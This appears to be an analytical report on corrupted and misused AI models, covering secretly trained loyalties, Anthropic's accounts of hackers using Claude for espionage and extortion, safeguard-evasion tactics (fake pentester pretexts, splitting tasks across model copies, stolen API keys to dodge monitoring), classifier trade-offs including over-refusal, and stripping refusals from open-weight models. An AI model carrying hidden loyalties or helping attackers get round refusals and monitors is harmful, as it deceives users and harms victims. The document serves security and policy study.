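### The same change by three people

Suppose someone adds a few thousand examples to a medical assistant's training data so that it recommends one company's painkiller whenever that is a reasonable choice, and nobody tells the patients. An intruder who owns shares in the drug company could do this by breaking into the developer's network. An employee who also owns shares could do it with her own login, without asking anyone. The chief executive could propose it openly inside the company as part of a commercial deal and get approval from every required reviewer.

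| Question | Intruder | Employee | Chief executive |
|---|---|---|---|
| What did someone change? | The training data, and through it the weights | The same | The same |
| Who had authority over it? | The company; the intruder had none | The company, which had not approved the change | The chief executive, with the reviewers' approval |
| Whom did it deceive or harm? | The company and the patients | The company and the patients | The patients |
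| Would a clean copy have done the same? | Less often | Less often | Less often, if the company ever made one |

The law treats the three differently. Banerjee and Aarne write that US law on economic espionage clearly applies when a foreign government is involved. In other cases, they expect prosecutors to use the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, but as far as they know, no court has tested it on an employee who subverts a model through legitimate access. The chief executive's case looks even harder to treat as a computer crime. Consumer protection law, which Virginia and Oregon are using against Musk's companies, may suit it better because it can deal with companies that mislead customers.

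Whether the change counts as corruption cannot depend on whether it harms users. The intruder has corrupted the assistant even if the painkiller is as good as its rivals and the patients lose nothing. A good-faith update that accidentally made the assistant worse at medicine could hurt far more people without corrupting it.

Lack of authority is a better test. It covers the intruder and the employee, and it would cover the employee even if she had announced what she did. But it does not cover the chief executive, which seems wrong. Her authority to decide what the company's product does doesn't let her agree, on the patients' behalf, that they will mistake an advertisement for medical advice.

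Banerjee and Aarne mention Volkswagen as a warning about concentrated power. The case also shows that a company's authority over its own software has limits. Volkswagen's own software cheated emissions tests, with no intruder involved, yet the company still agreed to spend up to $14.7 billion to settle US allegations of cheating and deceiving customers.

A test based on secrecy also covers changes the chief executive makes, but secrecy needs a narrower definition. Developers keep most details of their training secret for ordinary commercial reasons, and an unpublished filter setting is not corruption. Secrecy should count only when the company hides from people who rely on the model that someone has trained it to serve another party's interests. A change is corruption if it is secret in this sense or unauthorised, and the harm it does determines how serious it is. This definition largely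 agrees with Banerjee and Aarne's "secret or unauthorised", but it excludes ordinary trade secrets.

One could object that the chief executive's assistant works exactly as its developer built it, so the company is dishonest but the model is sound. The objection has some merit, especially if the model never existed without the loyalty. With no clean copy to compare the assistant against, the best substitute is the company's public description of the product. If the company promised impartial medical advice, the assistant doesn't match that description. If it promised nothing, "deception" may be a better word than "corruption".

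A published editorial policy differs from a hidden one because people can take its slant into account. PolitiFact reports that in July 2025 xAI told Grok, in publicly available instructions, to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". Readers could object or choose another chatbot. An open policy can still have terrible results, and Grok's antisemitic posts came after this one, but adopting a policy openly is not corruption.

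Banerjee and Aarne think that human organisations have already blurred the line between editorial standards and enforced loyalty. Disclosure makes that line clearer if it reaches the right people. If the assistant stated the drug company's deal beside each recommendation, the patient would know to treat the recommendation as advertising. A notice in a programmers' code repository would not help a patient who uses the assistant through a clinic's app.

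### Checking what a company discloses

A company can publish a fair-sounding policy and train its model to do something else, so outsiders have to check the model's behaviour against the policy. *Corporate Loyalty* (2026) tests whether models treat bad news about their own makers more gently than bad news about other companies. Its score runs from −1 to 1, where 1 means a model is entirely favourable to its maker and entirely unfavourable to the rest. xAI's models scored 0.15. This kind of audit doesn't require access to a company's training data, but it cannot show whether anyone intended the bias.

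Not all models favour their makers. *Value Leakage* (2026) tested whether a company's name on a post changed a model's estimate of the chance that language models would lead to human-level AI by 2035. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 did not raise their estimates when the name was OpenAI, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro lowered its estimate by about 3.9% when the name was Google. A developer whose models do favour it therefore can't dismiss the bias as unavoidable.

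Comparing answers would probably miss a loyalty as narrow as the one Lamerton and Roger trained. To find such a loyalty, outside auditors would need the training data, the weights and records of who approved each change. Lamerton and Roger suggest that methods for examining the model's internals may succeed where questioning failed, but they did not test any.

Companies have a legitimate reason not to publish all of this, since details of their defences could help a malicious insider. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) therefore proposes that they share most of the evidence about insider threats confidentially with regulators. It notes that even leading developers admit they cannot yet defend against sophisticated insiders, such as those working with a foreign intelligence service.

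*A research agenda for secret loyalties* recommends that strict controls on access to training also apply to executives, and that governments get their evaluation tools from someone other than the developer being tested. An auditor would also need access that cannot be withdrawn by the chief executive, who may control both the records and the people who approved the change to the model.

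## Espionage and extortion with unmodified Claude models

In a case of misuse, an auditor could inspect the model's weights, training data and system prompt and find nothing wrong. Since November 2025, Anthropic has reported several such cases, in which hackers used ordinary Claude models for spying or extortion. It labels each group with the letters GTG (Generative Threat Group) and a number. Most of the evidence comes from Anthropic, which can see how people use its models but also has a commercial interest in how the public judges them.

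### About 30 targets and a handful of break-ins

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed suspicious activity in Claude Code, a tool that lets Claude write and run programs. The company spent ten days mapping the operation and banned accounts as it found them. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the activity to a Chinese state-sponsored group, GTG-1002. The group tried to break into about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

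The group had built software to manage its attacks. An operator entered a target, and the software divided the work into small technical jobs, such as scanning a network or testing a stolen password, and gave them to several copies of Claude. It also stored the results, so an attack could resume days later. Claude mostly used open-source security tools.

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding a weakness, writing a program to exploit it and exploring the victim's network, while the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the break-in. In another, Claude spent two to six hours copying and sorting a victim's database, and the operator spent five to twenty minutes deciding what to take. In a shorter post published at the same time, Anthropic says that people made perhaps four to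 six critical decisions per campaign.

Claude's training should have made it refuse this work. The operators got round that by claiming to work for legitimate cybersecurity firms that were testing their clients' defences. Companies do pay testers to break into their systems, and a spy may type the same request as a tester. Claude could not check whether a contract existed. The operators also divided the work into jobs that looked harmless alone, without giving Claude the whole plan. Unlike the extortionist who simply asked for an encryption program, the group evaded a safeguard, so its conduct counts as misuse enablement in the NIST catalogue.

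Claude also made mistakes that hindered the attackers. It reported logins that did not work and presented public information as secret discoveries, so the operators had to check its results. The 80% to 90% figure is a share of the work done, including work that was useless.

### What critics doubted

Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, objected that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise. These are traces of an attack, such as internet addresses and file names, that other organisations can search for in their own systems. CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* reports that Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, replied that the company had shared them privately. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US government's cybersecurity agency, credited Anthropic for disclosing the attacks but said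 that outsiders still could not tell which tasks AI had sped up.

Others doubted that the campaign was significant. Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025) questions the value of the automation when so few of the attacks succeeded. It quotes Dan Tentler, founder of the security company Phobos Group, who refused to believe that attackers could get so much out of models that kept frustrating everyone else. The Stack reports that the AI researcher Yann LeCun accused Anthropic of scaring people so that governments would regulate open-source models out of existence.

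Part of the dispute over autonomy arises because the 80% to 90% figure covers the work done during attacks but not the building of the software that ran them. Klein told CyberScoop that building the software was the hardest part and required a lot of human work. He also said that Claude had to wait for a person to review its list of a target's systems before it could start testing them. Anthropic initially exaggerated the speed of the attacks, claiming thousands of requests per second in its post. The next day, it corrected this to thousands of requests, often several per second.

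Tentler's doubt is less convincing now. By June 2026, one of Anthropic's Mythos models had taken 31 minutes to write an attack on a publicly disclosed flaw in the core of Windows, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). That model was much stronger than the one GTG-1002 used, so the result doesn't prove the earlier account, but it makes the general claim easier to believe.

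Anthropic is still the main source for the details of the campaign. MITRE, a non-profit that maintains a standard catalogue of hacking techniques, has added an entry that names a "likely China nexus" group, but it follows Anthropic's description so closely that it adds little independent support. The question about the success rate also remains open, because nobody knows how many of the 30 targets the group would have broken into without Claude.

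It is unclear why a Chinese state group would use an American company's model when the company could watch what the group did. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, suggested to CyberScoop that the group wanted people to notice. A simpler explanation is that Claude was useful enough to be worth the risk. The next case fits that explanation better, since another state's hackers made the same choice.

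### Agents that rebuilt malware

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. One group, GTG-20006, spied on government ministries, embassies, think tanks and defence companies, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. Anthropic considers the work consistent with Russian state espionage. The group copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone parts and stole a complete software kit for a drone's vision system. It also took more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government agency.

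Anthropic's count of more than 20 targeted organisations may include some that appeared only in the group's plans or scans. CyberScoop therefore overstates the finding when it writes, in *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds*, that the campaign "hit" more than 20.

The group's most notable use of AI was to keep its malware hidden. Security products recognise many malicious programs by distinctive features of their files. Once a product recognises a program, the attackers have to change it, which used to take skilled people a lot of time. GTG-20006 had AI agents test whether security products could detect its malware, then alter and rebuild any detected program until the products no longer recognised it. The human operator stepped in mainly to edit the agents' written instructions.

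Anthropic concludes that "at least in theory" capable attackers can now get past new detections faster than defenders can produce them. The qualifier is justified, because Anthropic doesn't report how long the rebuilding took or how often it failed. Defenders can instead watch what a program does, such as copying a whole mailbox, because its behavior is harder to disguise than its file.

This case has better outside support than GTG-1002. In July 2026, Microsoft's *CaptiveCrunch* described a campaign that used compromised hotel Wi-Fi networks to reach travellers. Anthropic links this campaign to GTG-20006. Microsoft attributes it to part of Midnight Blizzard, a group that the US and British governments identify with Russia's foreign intelligence service. Microsoft observed the hackers using AI for "a significant portion of these operations", and one of their programs contained the kind of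 orderly explanatory comments that AI tools write. Microsoft thanks Anthropic and OpenAI for their help, so the two accounts aren't fully independent, but Microsoft had itself examined the malware and the hackers' control software.

### Extortion on a victim's account

GTG-50014 is Anthropic's label for several clusters of criminals it suspects of working with ShinyHunters, a collective that steals data and threatens to publish it unless the victim pays. The criminals took more than a terabyte of data, including millions of payment card records, from one technology provider and put it on a public website to pressure the company into paying a ransom.

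Claude helped the attackers work quickly. One affiliate broke into a software provider and then collected more than 2,100 sets of access tokens from over 40 of the provider's corporate customers. Anyone holding such a token can get into an account without a password. The operation took about 34 hours, and AI agents did nearly all the work. In another break-in, the attackers went from one stolen token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours.

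The criminals also stole access to AI by taking API keys, the secret strings that a company's software sends with each request to a hosted model so that the developer knows which customer to bill. They found keys in several victims' systems and used one for about three weeks. During that time they broke into a French retail chain, probed an identity-checking service and continued attacking a non-profit organisation.

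Anthropic says a thief can sell a stolen key, use it to run attacks at the victim's expense, and hide behind the victim's name, because the developer's records show a legitimate customer. Anthropic says the thieves took the keys from its customers and did not break into its own systems.

| Question | GTG-1002 | GTG-20006 | GTG-50014 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What did someone change? | Nothing in the model | Nothing in the model; the group wrote instructions for its own agents | Nothing in the model |
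| Who had authority over it? | Anthropic; the group had only a user's access | Anthropic; the group had only a user's access | Anthropic; for three weeks the group used a victim's access |
| Whom did it deceive or harm? | The organisations it broke into | Governments, companies and the people in their records | The victims of the thefts, including the owner of the key |
| Would a clean copy have done the same? | Yes; these were clean copies | Yes | Yes |

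Neither GTG-20006's written instructions nor the theft of the API key corrupted a model. The instructions resemble a system prompt, and a secret edit to a system prompt corrupted Grok, but the Russian operator was instructing his own agents and deceived nobody who relied on them. The theft was a breach of security, but it only gave the thieves access to the same model that every other customer used.

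### What the hackers could have done without AI

Developers call the difference that AI makes to an attack its uplift. Anthropic defines this as how much more harm people caused with AI than they would have caused without it:

uplift = harm done with AI − harm the same people would have done without AI

An investigator can estimate the harm done with Claude from the damage, but cannot observe the harm the attackers would have done without it. Klein thinks that GTG-1002's campaign would otherwise have needed a team of about ten people. If the group already had ten idle hackers, it could have carried out the same attacks without Claude, and the uplift in harm would be close to zero, though Claude would have saved it some wages. If it had only one, nearly all the harm might be uplift. The logs do not show how many people the group could have called on, so they are consistent with both cases.

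GTG-1002 also used free security programs that already automate parts of an intrusion, and a group that lost access to Claude might switch to a rival model or to an open-weight one without working safeguards. Anthropic sees only what happens on its own service. It can tell that Claude wrote a program, but it often can't tell whether the program worked or whether the attacker would have found something similar online.

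Anthropic tries to judge uplift by asking how AI affected an attack's speed, scale and depth. A three-hour break-in is evidence of increased speed only when compared with how long the same criminals took without AI. Autonomy is a poor measure of uplift because, according to Anthropic, a person directed every step in several of the most serious break-ins.

The case for substantial uplift is strongest for people working alone. Anthropic describes a French-speaking activist, GTG-50029, who got into at least 14 of 42 organisations connected with European politics and built a search engine for the stolen personal data. One person could hardly have done all that by hand in one spring. But the comparison is with what investigators would normally expect of one person, not with what this activist had done before.

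### The 832 banned accounts

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) gives a broader picture of misuse than a few famous cases can, because it covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. Automated safeguards and human investigators identified the accounts, and the three researchers, all at Anthropic, chose those with enough detail to match their activity to MITRE's catalogue.

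The sample thus leaves out everyone Anthropic failed to catch and everyone it banned without learning much about what they were doing. It can show what detected attackers did, but not how common misuse is or how skilled undetected attackers are. The most careful attackers are probably under-represented.

Most of these people used Claude to prepare attacks. About 67% developed malware with it, and 65% used it to disguise files or code. Only 54 accounts, or 6.5%, used it to move between computers inside a network they had entered. Those accounts had an average risk score of 56.4 out of 100, compared with 46.8 for the whole sample.

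The score adds up how threatening the person seems, how much the model contributed, and how much damage resulted or could have resulted. Guru and colleagues add the parts because multiplying them would give zero to someone who had built working malware but not yet used it. That makes sense for deciding whom to investigate first, but it also means an account can score highly without having harmed anyone, so the score does not measure uplift.

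The share of accounts with a medium or higher risk score rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise. If investigators learned to spot dangerous activity they had previously missed, the share would go up even if attackers had not changed. Requests for help with searching victims' accounts and extracting data also became more common, which is some evidence of a real change in behaviour, but better detection could have affected those figures too.

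The study is more useful for identifying dangerous users. Technical skill was only weakly related to the rest of the risk score, with a correlation of 0.28 (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). The number of techniques a person used was no better a guide to risk. GTG-1002 received the maximum score of 100 with 30 techniques, about as many as each of dozens of medium-risk accounts used. Unlike those accounts, it had linked the techniques together so that Claude could carry out most of an attack.

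### Who may use the strongest models

A developer's first chance to prevent misuse is when it decides who gets access to a model. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two are the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. Organisations doing legitimate work in those fields can apply to use Mythos.

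Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes three levels of access introduced for security teams in October 2026. The models open to everyone block most cybersecurity work. OpenAI likewise gives only vetted researchers, governments and companies unrestricted access to its hacking-capable models, according to Axios.

Verification addresses the pretext that GTG-1002 used, because a user who claims to be a security tester must now prove it to the company rather than just tell the model. But verification only establishes who opened an account, so a thief who steals a verified customer's key may gain the same access. Anthropic reports that criminals have already tried to reach restricted models through AI suppliers, evaluators and trusted-access programmes. One group, GTG-50020, attacked about 30 AI companies in roughly four days and tried more than a dozen ways to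 reach an unreleased Claude model, all of which failed.

Anthropic found no hacking with Fable or Mythos in the period its September report covers. That is encouraging but limited evidence, because Fable had been on general release only since June and investigators may have missed some misuse.

### Refusals and classifiers

A model may refuse a request. Developers can train it to refuse more readily, but it will then also refuse some legitimate requests. When Anthropic tested Sonnet 5 on hacking-related requests in Claude Code, the model refused malicious ones much more reliably than the earlier Sonnet 4.6 did, but it also refused harmless ones more often.

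Refusals are weakest against people who rephrase a request or divide it up. In a separate propaganda case in Anthropic's September report, Claude refused to name real people as militants, so the user attributed the claims to anonymous sources instead. GTG-1002 exploited the same weakness more systematically by dividing requests among copies of the model. A request to check whether a password works gives a model little reason to refuse, even if another copy handled the previous request to steal the password.

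Anthropic screens Fable in two stages, according to SC Media. The first looks for signs of misuse in the model's internal activity while it processes a request. The second examines the exchange with a classifier, a separate program that sorts requests or answers into allowed and forbidden. If the system blocks a request about hacking, a weaker model answers instead.

The developer has to decide how cautious the classifier should be. Anthropic describes a "safety margin" of harmless or low-risk requests that it blocks because they are close to harmful ones. A wider margin catches more attacks but also blocks more legitimate work. For Fable 5.1, released in September 2026, Anthropic chose a wide margin and accepted that it would block some harmless uses. The company found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak.

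Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in early tests, and about 60% fewer in cybersecurity. The drop could mean that the classifier got better at recognising harmless requests or that it started missing harmful ones. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before, which would mean the classifier improved.

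The classifiers can also be very effective against a known trick. After someone found a way round Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic added a classifier that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases, according to Poireault (2026) in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*. That figure is weak evidence of how well classifiers would block tricks nobody has found yet. Even a 1% failure rate matters if an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts would be 1 − 0.99^100, or 63%. However, a developer that keeps records should notice an account with dozens of blocked requests.

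### Monitoring and false alarms

Account monitoring reviews a customer's past activity, so it can connect tasks that seemed harmless individually. It exposed GTG-1002, whose pretext worked at first but whose attack lasted long enough to trigger detection. Anthropic has since begun developing ways to recognise long chains of automated actions, and it requires all traffic on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to be stored for 30 days (The Hacker News, 2026). This storage requirement reduces customers' privacy somewhat.

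Misuse is hard to detect mainly because attackers are rare. Suppose a developer screens 10 million conversations, of which 100 are malicious. Its detector catches 95% of the malicious ones and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the rest.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 100 malicious conversations | 95 | 5 |
| 9,999,900 other conversations | About 10,000 | About 9,989,900 |

Fewer than one in 100 of the flagged conversations is malicious, even though the detector classifies about 99.9% of conversations correctly. At ten minutes each, checking them all would take one person about 42 working weeks. If each conversation came from a different person, banning every flagged user would punish roughly 105 innocent people for each attacker.

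A second check can remove most of the false alarms. If it confirmed 90% of the real alarms and dismissed 99% of the false ones, about 86 real alarms and 100 false ones would remain, which one person could review in a week. But the developer would miss about nine more malicious conversations.

Grouping the alarms by account can help even more. Suppose the 10 million conversations come from 500,000 accounts with 20 conversations each, and the 100 malicious ones all come from five accounts. Each of those five would have about 19 alarms. If the false alarms fell at random, fewer than one innocent account, on average, would have three or more. The developer could quickly find all five attackers by investigating every account with at least three alarms.

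In practice, false alarms cluster on certain accounts. A genuine security tester asks suspicious-looking questions every day and would soon have more than three false alarms. Vetting such people in advance also makes monitoring easier, because the developer knows which accounts have a good reason to trigger alarms.

Stolen keys make the problem worse, because an attacker with 100 keys could hold one malicious conversation on each, and no account would reach three alarms. The French-speaking activist did something similar for a month, using software that switched between stolen keys so that his requests blended in with those of their owners. A developer can still look for the same unusual requests across many accounts, but without knowing which accounts the same attacker is using.

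### Bans and shared intelligence

Banning an account stops the attacker from using it, but usually after some harm has occurred. GTG-1002 had already broken into several organisations by the time Anthropic finished mapping the campaign. A banned user can also open another account under a false name. If the account belongs to a victim, blocking the stolen key interrupts the victim's service, while the thief moves on to another key. The company that owns the key may be better placed to act, since it can notice an unexplained bill and replace the key itself.

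Sharing intelligence makes it harder for an attacker to start again elsewhere. Anthropic says it passes information to authorities, other companies and victims. Microsoft has acknowledged help from Anthropic and OpenAI, which confirms that some of this sharing happens. An AI developer sees the requests that produced a malicious program, while a security company sees the program on victims' computers.

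Anthropic has also become more open since Beaumont's complaint. Its September 2026 report includes indicators of compromise, such as the internet addresses the attackers used and the names of their malware. These indicators go out of date quickly when a group can rebuild its programs automatically, as GTG-20006 did. Descriptions of how a group behaves are likely to stay useful for longer, and other developers can use them to look for the same group among their own customers, unless it has moved to an open-weight model on its own computers.

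## Removing the safeguards from an open-weight model

A hacker who runs an open-weight model on his own computers has no account for a developer to ban, and no classifier screens his requests. He can also change the weights until the model stops refusing him. He knows exactly what he has changed and does it to misuse the model, which distinguishes this from corruption, though the two look similar.

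### What it takes to remove refusals

Removing a model's refusals gives users access to abilities it already has. A model that refuses to write malware can often write it, and removing the refusals takes little further training. *TamperBench* (2026), a set of tests of how well safeguards survive tampering, cites earlier findings that a few harmful examples can suppress refusals. Even fine-tuning for an innocent purpose can weaken them. Once somebody has shared an altered copy, others can download it with almost no effort.

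The model also keeps most of its ability. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, removed the refusals from OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss. The altered version refused close to 0% of unsafe requests and kept its scores on benchmarks such as a test of graduate-level science.

Making a model better at causing harm is much harder than removing its safeguards, because the attacker needs specialist data, skilled staff and a lot of computing power. Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI assumed an attacker who could spend millions of dollars on computing but could not build a comparable model from scratch.

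### OpenAI's attack on its own model

Developers of open-weight models usually report how often a new model refuses unsafe requests. Refusal rates reveal little about what the model can do once somebody has removed the refusals. So before OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, Wallace and colleagues tried to make it as dangerous as they could in biology and cybersecurity. They used the larger of the two gpt-oss models and OpenAI's own reinforcement learning methods.

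| | Biology | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| Further training | Biology tasks, some related to creating threats, with a web browser | 264 hacking puzzles from competitions, with a command line and a web browser |
| Compared with OpenAI's o3 | One point better on one of four internal tests and worse on the rest; about level in outside tests | Worse on the puzzles; neither model completed an attack on a simulated network without hints |
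| Compared with other open-weight models | Usually the best, mostly by small margins | Not compared |

The team chose o3 as the main comparison model because it was already on the market and OpenAI had judged it below "High" capability. In biology, a model reaches "High" when it can give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat.

Most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and from the web browser. In cybersecurity the extra training barely helped. The original gpt-oss had never refused the hacking tests, so there were no refusals to remove. Its failures were mostly general, such as wasting time on slow commands or giving up on a promising approach too early.

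Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological capabilities available in open-weight models but would not advance them much. They write that the results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release it. The evidence supports their conclusion reasonably well for August 2025. The team did not give the rival open models the same hostile training, so the comparison probably overstated how far gpt-oss was ahead of them. But the team used small training sets and simple tools, so a determined attacker might have got more out of the model.

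Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that comparing each new model only with those already available can let small increases add up. If every release is 5% more capable than the best open model before it, ten releases raise capability by about 63% (1.05^10 ≈ 1.63) without any single developer taking a large step. They recommend also judging a model's absolute level of risk.

### The stronger open models of 2026

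The reassuring results for hacking were out of date within a year. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gives open and closed models the same tests. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) found that recent open models performed about as well as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025.

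The strongest open model in those tests was GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai. In a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, it kept pace with a leading closed model until about step 11 and then stalled. AISI estimates that the whole attack would take a human expert 20 hours. The simulated network had no active defenders, so a real network could be harder to attack.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, reports in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) that the model refused most of 30 openly malicious requests. But when no malicious purpose was stated, it never refused in ten tasks that involved turning a known browser flaw into a working attack. A hacker who words his requests neutrally may therefore not need to alter the weights. CAISI treats its results as a lower bound on misuse, because anyone who runs the model themselves can remove the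 remaining refusals.

Stronger models soon followed. Kimi K3, another Chinese open-weight model, scored 32% in CAISI's tests on the same benchmark of browser attacks, compared with 21% for GLM-5.2. In August, Z.ai reported 54.4% for its new GLM-5.3 and 78.0% for Anthropic's restricted Mythos 5, according to the journalists Baptista and Chen. Z.ai ran its own tests, so its figures may not be strictly comparable with CAISI's.

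In an analysis for Anthropic, *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Blanco (2026) reports in *GLM-5.3* that GLM-5.3 built working attacks in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. In April, Anthropic had given Mythos Preview only to selected organisations because it considered the model too risky to release more widely. About five months later, anyone could download a model that did nearly as well on this test.

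Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has an interest in making unrestricted models look dangerous. But the security firm Irregular also found GLM-5.3 unusually capable. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that the model completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model. Succeeding once in several attempts is a lenient standard, though an attacker can often try again.

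### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the model

Refusals are easy to remove because the model still has the ability to do what it refuses to do. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep models from acquiring dangerous knowledge at all. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens. They used all the data for one model, and for the others they removed most of the biology text that could help someone make a weapon.

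The strictest filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a blocklist, or 8% to 9% of the documents. A less strict version ran a classifier on the flagged documents from the last stage of training and restored the harmless ones. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

The team tested the models on biology questions that are related to weapons but harmless in themselves. When the filtered models had to judge each answer without seeing the other choices, they did no better than chance. They did as well as the unfiltered model on unrelated subjects.

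O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on 305 million tokens of the kind of text they had filtered out. The filtered models resisted the attack for all 10,000 training steps, each of which adjusted the weights. Earlier defences, which developers apply after pretraining, had failed within several hundred steps.

That is a large improvement, but 10,000 steps is still not much of an obstacle. The attack took about 17 hours on two specialised chips, which would cost roughly $100 at an assumed $3 per chip-hour, and running it for longer would cost little more. The 305 million tokens were less than 0.1% of the original training text. O'Brien and colleagues think the attacker's main difficulty would be finding good data. The harmless dataset they used came from a project that cost more than $200,000, and a dangerous one would probably be harder to assemble.

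OpenAI had also filtered hazardous biology out of the data for gpt-oss and roughly halved several other biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues found that halving those datasets made no substantial difference to the model's performance in biology. This is consistent with *Deep Ignorance*, because a model can still learn plenty from half of a large dataset.

The main limit of filtering is that a model can use information it never learned if someone puts it in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers. When they supplied the relevant summary with each question, the filtered models answered well. Adding a defence called circuit breaking, which disrupts a model's processing of harmful material, stopped the models from using the summaries. But no combination of defences withstood an attacker who fine-tuned the model and also supplied the information.

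O'Brien and colleagues point out that anyone who can find such a text can also read it without the model. That is a fair reply for simple facts, but it is less convincing when a novice needs help to understand or apply the text. The web browser also did help gpt-oss in biology.

Filtering would probably work less well against hacking. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that it suits precise knowledge found in a small share of documents, and note that it has not reliably prevented general tendencies such as producing abusive text. Hacking depends heavily on programming and carrying out long tasks, which are skills developers want a model to have.

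Other researchers are still trying to protect the finished model. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) proposes training a model against larger simulated attacks before release. However, *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) reports that existing defences are easy to defeat, and *A Few Steps Further* (2026) examines why they weaken as an attacker keeps training the model. Attackers have a lasting advantage because they can study the released model for as long as they like, and the developer can't repair their copies.

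### Altered models in circulation

Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* that the site hosted more than 6,500 models in July 2026 with labels indicating that their safeguards had been removed. Some uploaders advertised their models for cyberattacks, and one said a version of GLM-5.3 had produced working ransomware in tests. The site's rules forbid models designed to gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. In early October, Hugging Face removed a GLM-5.3 version marketed for attacks but left similar ones up and did not explain the difference.

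The count of 6,500 models does not show how many people use them for crime. One developer of software for removing refusals told Stokel-Walker that the process merely "turns a model into an answering machine". People may want such a model for fiction, security testing or research. Wallace and colleagues' examples of "uncensored" models include a version of DeepSeek's R1 that the search company Perplexity modified to answer questions that the Chinese government censors.

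Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, accepts that determined criminals could remove the safeguards themselves but objects to offering the stripped models to everyone. His objection seems a good reason for a hub to take down models advertised for attacks, even though uploaders can change the label and people will keep using copies they have already downloaded.

The evidence of sexual abuse is clearer. In June 2026 the publication Transformer reported that Hugging Face was hosting tools for making fake nude images of senior US political figures, including a former member of Donald Trump's cabinet. Once people have downloaded such a tool, nobody can restrict it the way X restricted Grok's image tool after the flood of pictures in January.

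For hacking, the public evidence is thinner. *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum as alternative to ChatGPT and Claude* (Markovic, 2026) describes a subscription service called Luciferus, which the security company Sophos found could generate malware. A service like this may run on an altered open model, but its advertising is poor evidence of that. *Uncensored AI Service Tied to Grok, Despite Its No-Jailbreak Claims* (Todd) reports that Kriminal, another service for criminals, was reselling jailbroken access to Grok. In that case nobody had altered a model, and xAI could try to cut off the access.

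By 6 October, more than a month after Z.ai released GLM-5.3's weights, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model. According to Blanco, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argues that this weakens the case for banning open models. The lack of attributed attacks counts against predictions of immediate disaster, but a month is short and such attacks would be hard to trace. Anthropic could link Claude to several break-ins because it had the attackers' conversations with the model. When attackers run a private copy of a model, those records exist only on their own computers, and investigators may find the malware without learning which model wrote it.

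### A private copy and a copy passed off as the original

Suppose a man removes the refusals from an open-weight model and uses it to plan break-ins. He also uploads the altered file to a public hub under the original developer's name. A charity downloads it, believing it is the original, and uses it to build a homework assistant for teenagers. One of them asks how to make a dangerous chemical at home, and the assistant explains how.

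| Question | The man's private copy | The copy passed off as the original |
|---|---|---|
| What did someone change? | The weights | The same weights |
| Who had authority over it? | The man, over his own copy | The man over his own copy, but not over what appears under the developer's name |
| Whom did it deceive or harm? | It deceived nobody; he harmed the people he attacked | The charity, which trusted the file, and the teenagers |
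| Would a clean copy have done the same? | Often not, without a jailbreak | Probably not; it would usually have refused |

The last question has nearly the same answer for both copies, so it can't be used to tell misuse from corruption here. The distinction depends on whether anyone relied on the model without knowing about the change. Only the man who altered the private copy relies on it, and it does what he expects, so his attacks are misuse. The charity and the teenagers are victims of corruption because they trusted a model that somebody had secretly changed.

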